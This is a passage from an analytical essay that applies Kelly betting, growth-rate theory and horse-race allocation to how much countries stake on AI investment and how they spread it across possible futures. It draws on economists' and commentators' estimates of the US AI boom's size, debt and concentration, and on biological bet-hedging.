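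Both sides make concessions. Peters accepts that each of his growth rates is mathematically identical to the change in some utility function, and that expected values may suit a large collective that shares its resources. He describes growth maximisation as a null model, a simple starting point with the shortcomings that implies. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (Price and Connaughton, 2023), which uses Peters's approach, says that the growth maximiser is guaranteed to end up richest only in the limit of infinite time. On the other side, Toda admits that the argument from logarithmic utility will not persuade people who reject expected utility altogether. Doctor and colleagues agree that growth is central to many parts of economics and that expected utility often fails to describe how people behave. They think the two approaches "should collaborate" on experiments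 like the one in Copenhagen.

Samuelson's objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it changes less for a country than it might appear to.

Anyone whose *γ* is 1 or more should stake the Kelly fraction or less, and both utility curves in the earlier extinction gamble meet that condition. Only a government with an unusual appetite for risk could justify staking more. Most countries therefore have to decide how far below the Kelly fraction to stay.

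### Caution without a utility curve

A planner can have good reason for caution without logarithmic utility or any other utility curve. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models a risk-neutral planner who chooses between a safe and a risky action in each round. Zero is an absorbing state, and a planner who reaches it incurs a fixed penalty. Chen finds the best policy by comparing actions on their immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the position each leads to.

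In the main example, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise removes 30, for an average gain of 5.1. A planner who looked only one round ahead would always take the risky action. But a single loss would ruin a planner with 30 or less, who would then miss all future gains. For a planner whose total is far above zero, those gains are worth about 5.1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 102, since Chen discounts each round by 5%. The best policy is to take the safe action until the planner can survive a loss, and then switch to the risky one.

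The best policy reverses when even the safe action leads to ruin. In Chen's example of decline, the safe action removes 16 a round. The risky action adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise removes 50, so it loses 18 on average. A planner with 16 or less should still gamble, because only a win can postpone ruin. In all 69 versions of decline that Chen tested, gambling was the best choice when the planner was closest to ruin.

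This reasoning supports an extreme bet on AI only if the safe course ends in ruin. A government that thought its country was in terminal decline could use it to defend such a bet. The American Treasury officials whom Allison describes, who see an AI boom as their best hope of escaping the federal debt, may be tempted to do so, but slow growth with heavy debt is far less bad than ruin. Chen's planner also knows the exact odds, which no government does.

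An absorbing state gives growth maximisers a reason for caution too. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) proves that, for a favourable bet, the best stake is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever the bettor could hit a ruin boundary within the time available. In the earlier example, the country starts at 100 and loses its creditors below 60. If its growth then stops for good, its expected growth over a very long run is proportional to its growth rate while the programme lasts multiplied by its chance of survival. At full Kelly, this product is 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. It is highest at about 54% of Kelly, where it is 0.79 × 0.75 = 0.59.

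### Alexander's bets on civilisation

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly's reasoning to AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a response to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had used the history of opposition to nuclear power to warn against confident predictions of disaster. Alexander agreed that societies had been far too timid about nuclear power, and called technology in general a great bet. But he argued that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything on one bet, which a good gambler never does. If ten such technologies each had an even chance of bringing abundance or killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

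Some of Alexander's readers replied that AI research is a series of bets. A chess program was one and ChatGPT was another, and a Kelly bettor would raise the stakes gradually as long as the results were good. Raising them gradually is sensible when each step can cause only limited harm and gives some warning about the next. It works less well if the danger begins at a threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because even many harmless steps then reveal little about the step that crosses it.

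Splitting a bet also helps only if the odds are good. One reader described a gambler who has $1,000, needs $2,000, and can make only even-money bets that win 30% of the time. Staking all $1,000 at once works 30% of the time. Staking $100 at a time until the money doubles or runs out works about once in 4,800 attempts.

Other readers argued that abstaining is also a bet. One said that a complete refusal is the real all-in bet, because a country can develop AI to many degrees but a ban has none. That overlooks the fact that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Abstaining is still risky, though, if AI would reduce other dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation this century, and that AI would halve it. A country that cared only about survival should then accept AI if AI's own chance of ending civilisation was below about 5%. That threshold would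 rule out Alexander's even odds but easily allow a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Several readers also complained that Kelly betting follows from expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. Alexander had asked readers to imagine a risk-neutral gambler, who should stake everything each time. One reader answered that Kelly's formula maximises growth and assumes nothing about utility. Both points are correct, but the advice to maximise growth still needs some justification. Alexander's conclusion about an even chance of extinction does not depend on Kelly, because with the flatter utility curve from the earlier extinction gamble, no amount of consumption would make that risk worth taking.

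### Few rounds and infinite losses

Kelly's advice is weakest for someone who will bet only a few times. Arcos and colleagues show that a gambler with a limited number of bets must trade the size of the return against the chance of getting it, and that the best choice depends on the gambler's risk aversion. Aiming for a good typical result doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a bettor with the 60% coin stakes the same fraction every round and wants the highest possible median.

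| Rounds | Wins in the median run | Stake that maximises the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 20% |

The bettor should stake everything with one round left and nothing with two left. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (2026) proves that strategies of this kind approach the Kelly strategy as the number of rounds grows, but this may take many rounds. One commenter on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a forum post inspired by Peters, describes a coin game in which, even over 300 rounds, a Kelly bettor earns substantially less than someone who works out the best stake for each position.

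It is unclear what counts as a round for a country that bets on AI. If each annual budget is a round, the 1,050 rounds that give a Kelly bettor a 95% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor would take 1,050 years. If each generation of AI models is a round, there may be only a handful before AI either transforms the economy or disappoints, and the odds will change each time.

Total losses cause a separate problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In ordinary betting, a Kelly bettor avoids this by always keeping something back, but a country cannot keep anything back from extinction. Its expected log wealth is minus infinity whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in a billion, so a strict Kelly bettor rejects both gambles and cannot say which is worse. Abstaining does not solve the problem, since a world without advanced AI also has some chance of extinction.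 Every option then scores minus infinity, and the Kelly rule cannot be used to choose between them.

One way around this problem is to pretend that extinction leaves a tiny remainder. Suppose AI will either double a country's wealth or reduce it to a small fraction *r*. Someone with logarithmic utility should accept the gamble if the chance of disaster is below ln 2 ÷ (ln 2 + ln(1/*r*)). That limit is about 9% if the remainder is a thousandth, 5% if it is a millionth and 3% if it is a billionth. Growth theory offers no reason to choose one remainder over another. Economists such as Jones instead give death a finite value.

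Doctor and colleagues constructed an example in which growth rates mislead even though nobody's wealth reaches zero. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ instead. The first process has the higher average growth rate, even though it is certain to leave the person with almost nothing and the second has a 99.97% chance of turning $10,000 into $10 million. The second process's collapse is very unlikely in three rounds, though it would almost certainly happen if the rounds went on forever.

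## How large and how concentrated national AI stakes are

Kelly's formula gives a stake as a share of the bankroll, so anyone who thinks a country is betting too much on AI has to define the bankroll. For the United States in 2026, AI's share ranges from under 1% to more than 80%, depending on which total it is measured against.

### Output, wealth and share prices

The lowest figure comes largely from official statistics. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in AI data centres and their equipment was about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. No official series separates AI computers from other computers, so Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, extends the pre-2023 trend in computer spending and counts everything above it as AI. If companies have cut back on ordinary office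 computers to pay for AI, the true figure is higher.

In June, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter and expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, so their spending would have to rise to an average of about $190 billion in each remaining quarter. The research firm TS Lombard expects spending on AI and data centres to equal about 2% of American GDP in 2026, as Roeloffs (2026) reports in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. That would be a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took, but the projection assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of data centres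 by 2032.

Graham Allison gives a far higher figure for a different total in *Foreign Policy*, writing, in Huxiu's translation, that AI data centres account for half of all American business investment. American businesses invest roughly 14% of GDP, so half would be 7% of GDP, or about $2.2 trillion, nearly three times what TS Lombard expects the whole world to spend on AI this year. TS Lombard's figures imply that AI's share of American business investment is about a seventh. Allison's claim is more plausible for the growth of business investment, since Juniewicz finds that AI infrastructure is the main source of growth in private investment.

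National wealth is a better measure of the bankroll than annual output for a programme that lasts many years. Spending 3.6% of output a year for eight years adds up to 29% of one year's output, or about 6% of national wealth if wealth is five times output, as in the earlier example. But much of that investment will have lost its value by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects AI chips to lose their competitive value in three to five years. If spending is level and the equipment lasts four years, the data centres standing in 2032 would be worth about 15% of a year's output, or 3% of national wealth.

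The stakes look much larger when measured by stock market value. Allison reports that AI companies made up more than 40% of the market even before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026. He expected the share to pass half once OpenAI and Anthropic listed too. These percentages depend on which companies count as AI companies. Allison credits AI companies with 85% of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?* cites a Goldman Sachs figure of about 50% for the ten largest AI stocks. Only part of Microsoft's and Alphabet's value is at stake, because they would still sell office software and advertising if AI disappointed.

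Share prices can fall a long way without destroying anything physical. On 6 November, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, wrote that markets had lost $2.5 trillion the day before. That loss was about three times what the five largest American data-centre companies expect to invest this year, but it left the data centres intact. The danger to the wider economy is that people who feel poorer spend less. A chart in Huxiu's translation shows that AI-related shares added about $23 trillion to the S&P 500 between the release of ChatGPT and May 2026. If half of that vanished and shareholders cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $350 billion, or 1.1% of American GDP.

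AI's share is highest in venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies. Allison reports that AI start-ups received more than 80% of this money worldwide in the first half of 2026. Venture funds hold only a small part of national wealth, so a country could survive losing everything invested in them. The larger loss may be the companies that never get started. West warned the senators that the large amount of capital going into AI could undermine future innovation as the market makes "a singular bet on AI".

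Governments themselves have spent relatively little on AI. According to analysts at the rating agency Moody's, cited by Fortune (2026), spending earmarked for AI is often only a fraction of a percent of GDP, although many costs are hidden. Goertzel points out that a government's main asset is its future tax revenue, which gives the American government a large indirect stake in AI. It may soon have a direct stake too. Allison writes that Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman are all looking for ways to make the government a major shareholder in AI companies. Those shares would tend to lose value just when tax revenue was falling and more people needed benefits.

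### Debt and future commitments

The five largest data-centre companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) used to fund their investment from their own cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that their capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It should exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their operating cash flow for the first time. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, already described a move from cash to debt.

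Most of what AI companies have committed to pay is not on their balance sheets. David Roche estimates in *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that the largest data-centre companies and AI laboratories have $356 billion of long-term debt and $248 billion of lease liabilities. They also have off-balance-sheet commitments of about $900 billion for further leases and $1.5 trillion for purchases. The total is about $3 trillion, or 9% of a year's American output, and only a fifth of it is on the balance sheets.

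That total is a poor measure of how much the companies could lose. If a company has promised to buy $10 billion of chips and can resell them for $4 billion, it loses $6 billion. The commitments also overlap with the investment that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, so adding the two would count some data centres twice.

Debt matters mainly because it spreads losses to people who never chose to bet on AI. When the dot-com boom ended in 2000, shareholders took most of the losses and the recession was mild. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had borrowed heavily, and the damage was far worse. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that AI companies increasingly raise money through private lenders, joint ventures and separate companies set up to own a single project. Roche describes how a large firm such as Meta may guarantee the debts of a separate company that buys chips and builds a data centre, which means the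 large firm has to pay if the separate company cannot.

### Allison on what failure would cost

Allison calls all this America's "cosmic bet" on AI, a phrase that CFIR quotes with approval. He thinks a crash could do more damage than the one in 2008, and might cause another Great Depression. The government would be in a weak position to respond, since it runs a deficit of nearly 6% of GDP and pays more in interest than it spends on defence. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have also become important customers of the leading AI companies, so a crash could disrupt their suppliers as well as their budgets.

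The bet could fail even if the technology works, because competition might push prices too low for investors to recover their money. Allison cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model comparable to DeepSeek's for complex programming. OpenAI cut the price of its fastest model for heavy workloads by 80% three weeks after releasing it. Analysis by the consultancy Bain suggests technology companies need another $2 trillion of AI revenue to make their spending profitable.

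The revenue could also arrive too late. Goertzel supposes that AI revenue starts at about $100 billion in 2026, doubles every 18 to 24 months, and passes $1 trillion a year between 2031 and 2033. But much of the debt must be refinanced between 2028 and 2030, when revenue would be only $300–500 billion a year. Goertzel puts the shortfall over those three years at about $1.8 trillion. Lenders who expected the later revenue could cover the gap, but if they were too frightened to lend, companies with a sound long-term business would go bankrupt. The Situational Awareness hedge fund got into trouble in a similar way, because its debts came due before its forecast could come true.

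Allison's argument is strongest on the stock market, which is clearly concentrated. His comparison with 1929 is more speculative, because a fall in share prices becomes a depression only if it also brings down lenders. The move towards debt makes that more likely than it was two years ago.

### Why twenty AI companies can amount to one bet

Backing many AI companies spreads a country's risk less when the companies' results are more closely correlated. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

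Suppose there are *n* equal bets, each with variance *σ*², and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average comes from *n* terms for the separate bets and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs:

(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²) ÷ *n*² = *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent bets has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of bets:

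*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 20 companies with a correlation of 0.8, this is 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of companies | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Adding companies soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent bets can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.8, even a million companies are equivalent to at most 1.25 independent bets.

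Treating correlated bets as independent leads to very large errors in the size of the stake. If each of the 20 companies has a volatility of 50%, a portfolio of all 20 has a volatility of 11% when they are independent and 45% when their correlation is 0.8. An investor who wrongly assumed independence would therefore stake about 16 times the Kelly amount.

The 0.8 figure is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a high correlation. AI companies use very similar techniques and train on very similar data, as Marcus argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), so a technical limit that stopped one would probably stop the others. They also own shares in one another and depend on the same few customers. Nearly all of them need chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a war over Taiwan would hit the whole industry at once.

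Competition between AI companies, by contrast, hardly changes the country's total stake. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, one company's loss is the other's gain. Having twenty companies therefore protects a country fairly well against backing the wrong one, but does little to protect it against weak demand for AI, a rise in interest rates or a war. November's fall in share prices seems to have been one of these broader shocks. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes it to rising debt, softening revenue, fear of a political backlash and an alleged Chinese espionage operation against Nvidia's chief executive.

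### Has the United States bet past the Kelly limit?

In an August 2026 essay, "Leopold's Folly", Marcus treated the collapse of Situational Awareness as a warning about the whole American economy. By Goertzel's account, Marcus argues that American companies, investors and increasingly the government have gone "Full Kelly" on generative AI, each borrowing heavily to make the same bet. Goertzel agrees that the bets are large and correlated, but attributes them to rivalry with China rather than carelessness.

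Betting full Kelly would not by itself doom a country, since growth stays above the return on cash up to twice that stake. Marcus's warning therefore holds only if the country is well past full Kelly or has a good reason to stay far below it.

Nobody has estimated AI's expected excess return or its variance, the two numbers that would settle how much a country should bet on it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) comes closest. It works backwards from how much companies are investing to the gains that would make the investment worthwhile. The results range from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030. Even a narrower range would not show whether investors are betting too much, because the method assumes their investment is sensible. If they are too optimistic, the estimated gains will be too high.

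For the present stakes to be right under the Kelly formula, AI would have to earn an excess return equal to the stake multiplied by the variance. The table uses a volatility of 50%, Brown's assumption for a concentrated AI portfolio.

| Bettor | Stake in AI | Yearly excess return that makes it full Kelly | Yearly excess return that makes it half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country, measured by its wealth | 3% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
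| An investor who holds the whole American stock market | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| An investor with fourfold leverage | 400% | 100% | 200% |

As a share of national wealth, the US stake in AI is small enough that beating cash by less than one percentage point a year would justify it. Even if a crash also cost the country a tenth of a year's output, or 2% of its wealth, the stake would rise only to 5% of wealth and the required margin over cash to 1.25 percentage points a year. On this measure, the claim that the United States has bet past the Kelly limit looks wrong unless AI investment is a bad bet altogether.

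Marcus has a better case about shareholders. If AI shares beat cash by 5% a year with 50% volatility, the Kelly stake is 20%, and an investor with 40% in AI is at double Kelly and can expect no more long-run growth than from cash. But this result is sensitive to the volatility. At 30%, which may be closer to the truth for a company as large as Microsoft, 40% is the Kelly stake if the shares beat cash by only 3.6% a year. The formula also treats the rest of the portfolio as cash, but other shares would probably fall in an AI crash too.

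These calculations cover money alone, and leave out any stake in the country's independence or survival.

Goertzel adds that a financial crash would be almost no evidence about whether AI works, since he expects one in the next few years whether AGI arrives in 2029, 2035 or much later. Marcus tends to conflate the question of whether there will be a crash with the question of whether AI works.

### What a bust would leave behind

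A country's loss can differ greatly from its investors' losses. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that turns out to be worth $4 billion. Its investors lose $6 billion. If foreigners hold a quarter of the investment, American investors lose $4.5 billion. If cheap computing also gives American users $3 billion of benefits beyond what they pay, the country loses only $1.5 billion. A recession could easily make the country's loss larger than its investors' losses, because people who own no shares can lose their jobs too.

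Earlier investment booms left useful infrastructure behind. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists the American canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom among past cases of overinvestment followed by a market fall. The railways stayed in use for generations. Goertzel credits the fibre-optic cable that lay unused in 2002 with making later internet services and cloud computing affordable.

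AI data centres will probably leave behind less of lasting value than railways did. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, with roughly $27 billion going on computing equipment and $14 billion on buildings and power supply. The buildings and power supply could serve a later owner for decades, much as railways did, but the chips may be out of date in four years. A campus that stood half empty for that long would waste much of its computing equipment, the most expensive part. Goertzel is more hopeful, arguing that a glut of older but working chips would make experiments very cheap and might help researchers find the next important method.

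### China's cheaper bet

China appears to have much less money at stake. Allison reports that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as the largest American data-centre companies did. That excludes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and state-funded projects. TS Lombard expects the United States to account for more than 80% of this year's $800 billion of world AI spending. As a rough upper limit, China would then spend less than $160 billion, or under 1% of its annual output, even if no other country spent anything.

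Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so anyone can run and adapt them for free. This has won the companies many users. Allison says that Chinese models now account for nearly two thirds of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Their share of revenue must be much smaller. If Chinese companies process two tokens for every American one but charge a tenth as much per token, they earn only about 17% of the combined revenue. An American company with that income could not pay for its data centres, but Chinese companies have spent much less, so they have less to recover.

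It is unclear how much of China's lower spending is by choice. Allison argues that it could afford more, with $3.6 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion last year. But American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in translation by Huxiu as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是“帝国技术”* (2026) (roughly, "AI is an imperial technology"), Eric Schmidt, Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen write that China has ample electricity and factories but lacks the best chips, while the United States has the chips but an ageing power grid. Goertzel says that China made about 20% of its own AI chips in 2023 and makes more than 40% this year, so its spending may rise as the shortage eases.

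AI overinvestment would also play out differently in the United States and China. American AI companies raise money from markets, where investors can withdraw it in days. Chinese companies rely more on state banks, which can carry bad loans for years, so Goertzel expects overinvestment there to lead to excess capacity and falling prices rather than a sudden crash.

China is risking less money, but its bet is not safer in every way. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, a country that spends a tenth as much is betting that it can stay close behind. If it falls too far behind, it could lose its security without losing much capital.

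### Countries that cannot afford a frontier programme

Most countries cannot make even a small bet on frontier AI, because the smallest useful project is too large for them. A country with an annual output of $100 billion and national wealth of $500 billion would have to spend 41% of a year's output to build a one-gigawatt campus. Even a 200-megawatt campus, at $8.2 billion, would take 1.6% of its wealth. If the Kelly fraction for such a project were 1%, the right stake would be $5 billion, too little to build even the smaller campus. The country would have to share a project with others or stay out. The data centre is only part of the cost. According to Marcus, Anthropic reportedly spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models.

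Using AI is much cheaper than building it. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that governments with high debts have little room in their budgets for expensive AI programmes but can still help businesses use the technology. The possible gains are large compared with the cost. Moody's, citing International Monetary Fund figures, says that using AI to improve tax collection could bring in up to 1.3% of GDP in countries where enforcement is weak.

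Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen expect countries that depend on American or Chinese models, chips and cloud services to become subject to decisions made in Washington or Beijing. A country can limit this risk by using both American and Chinese models, or by running open models on its own computers.

Richer countries without a leading AI laboratory could also bargain for access to AI models if they have companies that the rest of the world cannot easily replace. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby calls complete independence in AI a pipe dream, since even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. He advises European leaders to strengthen hard-to-replace companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the British chip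 designer Arm. But a country that relies on one such company has a concentrated stake in AI, because an AI crash would reduce both the company's orders and the country's bargaining power.

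## Dividing a national stake among possible futures

A government that has decided how much to stake on AI still has to choose which futures to prepare for. Kelly solved a simple version of this problem in the same 1956 paper that gave his formula for a single bet. Later writers usually describe this version as a horse race.

### Kelly's horse race

Exactly one horse wins each race. The bettor divides the whole bankroll among the horses, and only the money on the winner pays anything. Suppose horse *i* wins with probability *pᵢ* and then pays *oᵢ* for each unit staked on it. A bettor who puts a share *fᵢ* on that horse multiplies the bankroll by *fᵢoᵢ* if it wins. Growth per round, summed over all the horses, is

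*G* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*fᵢoᵢ*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln *oᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* ln *fᵢ*

The bettor's choice affects only the second sum, which does not contain the odds. Moving a little money onto horse *i* raises that sum at a rate of *pᵢ*/*fᵢ*. At the best split this rate is the same for every horse, because otherwise the bettor could gain by moving money from one to another. The shares are therefore proportional to the probabilities, and since both add up to 1,

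*fᵢ* = *pᵢ*

The odds don't affect the best split because doubling a horse's payout doubles the return on any stake. Whenever that horse wins, this adds ln 2 to the logarithm of the bettor's wealth, whatever the split, so the bettor has no reason to move money between horses.

*Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives an example with three outcomes, which have chances of 10%, 30% and 60% and pay 100, 10 and 1.5 times the stake. The best way to split the bankroll is to match those chances, even though money on the third outcome returns only 90 cents on the dollar on average. The bettor loses a tenth of the bankroll whenever the third outcome occurs, but over many rounds the bankroll grows by about 64% a round. If the first outcome paid 1,000 times the stake, the bettor would still put only 10% on it. Similarly, a country can have good reason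 to spend money on a likely future even if that spending loses money on average.

The odds do matter if the bettor can hold cash and the bookmaker takes a cut. In another of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, guaranteeing a $1 payout by betting on all four outcomes costs about $1.06. A Kelly bettor keeps 82% in cash and bets on only two outcomes. A bettor with a risk aversion coefficient of 0.1, who is close to risk-neutral, keeps less than 3% in cash and puts 71% on the outcome with the highest expected return. A government's equivalent of cash is uncommitted money.

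### What a wrong split costs

The growth lost by choosing some other split is

*D* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*fᵢ*)

This quantity is the relative entropy between the bettor's beliefs and allocation. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the bettor puts nothing on an outcome that could happen.

Suppose a government sees a 20% chance of fast AGI, a 50% chance that AI spreads gradually through the economy, and a 30% chance that AI progress plateaus. It still puts 80% of its stake on fast AGI, 15% on gradual spread and 5% on a plateau.

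| Future | Chance | Share of stake | Contribution to lost growth | Wealth compared with the matched split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AGI | 20% | 80% | −0.28 | 4 times |
| Gradual spread | 50% | 15% | 0.60 | 30% |
| Plateau | 30% | 5% | 0.54 | 17% |

The total loss is about 0.86 in log growth. Since *e* to the power −0.86 is 0.42, the country ends a round with about 42% of what the matched split would have given it, as a compound average over many rounds. In any single round, it has four times as much, 30% as much or 17% as much.

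The same formula gives the loss from holding the wrong beliefs. Suppose a sprinter thinks the chances are really 80%, 15% and 5%. The next table shows what each split would typically yield, compared with the best possible split, depending on who is right.

| Split (fast, gradual, plateau) | If 20/50/30 is right | If 80/15/5 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20/50/30 | 100% | 43% |
| 80/15/5 | 42% | 100% |
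| Equal thirds | 93% | 62% |
| Average of the two views | 82% | 82% |

A government therefore loses about as much here by underpreparing for AGI as by overpreparing. If it cannot decide between the two views, it loses only 18% by averaging them.

A bettor can also learn the right split from results, but this takes many rounds. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026) describe a method invented by the information theorist Thomas Cover. It averages all possible splits, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. According to the notes, with three outcomes the method is guaranteed to lose at most 0.015 a round over 1,000 rounds compared with the best fixed split. Over ten rounds, that limit rises to 0.56 a round, not much less than the loss from the badly concentrated split above.

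### How countries differ from bettors

Kelly thought the theory might apply outside gambling wherever people can reinvest their profits and control how much they put into each category. Countries can only partly do either, and their choices also differ from a horse race in other ways.

Many national investments pay in several futures, whereas a bet on one horse pays nothing if another wins. Suppose fast AGI has a 20% chance. A frontier data centre returns 4 times its cost if AGI arrives and 0.2 times if it does not. A broader package of power stations, factory robots and training returns 2 times its cost with AGI and 1.2 times without. If the country matches the probability by putting 20% of its bankroll into the data centre and the other 80% into the broader package, the bankroll compounds at about 19% a round over many rounds. If it puts everything into the broader package, the rate is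 about 33%.

*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) gives the general solution for two futures and two investments. If the data centre returns *a* with AGI and *c* without it, and the broader package returns *b* and *d* respectively, the data centre should get nothing until the chance of AGI reaches *b*(*d* − *c*) ÷ (*ad* − *bc*), and everything once the chance reaches *a*(*d* − *c*) ÷ (*ad* − *bc*). In the example these thresholds are 45% and 91%, so at a 20% chance of AGI the data centre should get nothing.

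Some investments are also useless below a minimum size. The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht estimates that American allies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him. A group that could raise only $250 billion would therefore be unable to build one. The cost would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

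Suppose the chances are again 20%, 50% and 30%, and a frontier programme achieves nothing unless it gets at least 30% of the country's stake. Raising the share from 20% to 30% lowers typical wealth by only about 3%. If the minimum is 60%, raising the share to meet it lowers typical wealth by 28%. The country might then do better to stay out and buy access from whoever reaches AGI first. If staying out left it with a quarter of the wealth it would otherwise have had in the AGI future, its typical wealth would be about 9% lower. The frontier programme would then be the better choice only if its minimum share was below about 41%.

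Another cheap option is to build open models that stay a few months behind the leaders. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that Americans would object to a follower that could reliably stay only four months behind. They would have just those four months to prepare for each new danger before terrorists and hostile states had the same technology, and the follower would undercut American companies worth about $1 trillion each.

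The rounds also do not repeat as neatly for a country as they do for a bettor. A bettor finds out which horse won, collects the winnings and bets again. A country may not know for years which future it is in, since an apparent plateau could be a pause before AGI. It also cannot easily change its split, because it cannot turn a data centre into a shipyard. Iyengar and Cover's *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs* adds trading costs to the horse race but still assumes that the bettor can trade. And if AGI gave one country lasting control, there might be no next round for the others. Long-run growth would then be a poor reason to match shares to probabilities, although a government with logarithmic utility would still do so for a single race.

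Finally, spending money on AGI probably brings it closer, whereas betting on a horse does not make it run faster. A country that puts 80% of its stake on fast AGI may therefore raise the chance of that future above 20%.

### Bet-hedging in plants and animals

Organisms face a similar problem when they cannot predict the weather. Some desert plants produce seeds that do not all germinate in the same year, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. If every seed sprouted at once, a single dry year could wipe out the plant's descendants. Kelly's mathematics applies here too, because descendants multiply from one generation to the next, much as a bankroll multiplies from one bet to the next.

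In one of Tal and Tran's examples, each generation meets one of two environments at random. Offspring suited to the first environment triple in number there but shrink to a tenth in the second. Offspring suited to the second multiply by 1.8 there but shrink to a fifth in the first. When the first environment has a 59.4% chance of occurring, a lineage grows fastest if 60% of its offspring are suited to it. The best share is very close to the environment's probability because offspring do so badly in the wrong environment.

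Tal and Tran also study short contests in which a lineage can die out. Two lineages live through the same sequence of environments for a fixed number of generations, and either goes extinct if its numbers fall below a threshold. A lineage wins if only its rival dies out, or if both survive and it ends up larger. Without an extinction threshold, the growth-maximising (Kelly) split is an equilibrium however few generations the contest lasts, meaning that neither lineage can improve its chances by switching to another split. In simulations, this remains true when the threshold is low, but at higher thresholds the equilibrium can move away from the Kelly split or disappear, and sometimes there are several equilibria.

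This is compatible with the earlier proof that a ruin boundary always pushes the best stake below the Kelly fraction, because that proof concerns a bettor maximizing expected growth, while success for Tal and Tran's lineages means beating a rival. The simulations could also miss a small shift, since a small population can divide its offspring in only a limited number of ways.

The result for short contests may encourage governments, because countries will not get thousands of rounds either. However, the margin of victory or defeat makes no difference to a lineage in this model, while it matters a good deal to most governments. It is also hard to confirm that wild organisms hedge their bets because, as Tal and Tran point out, the variety within a population may come from genetic differences instead.

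### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

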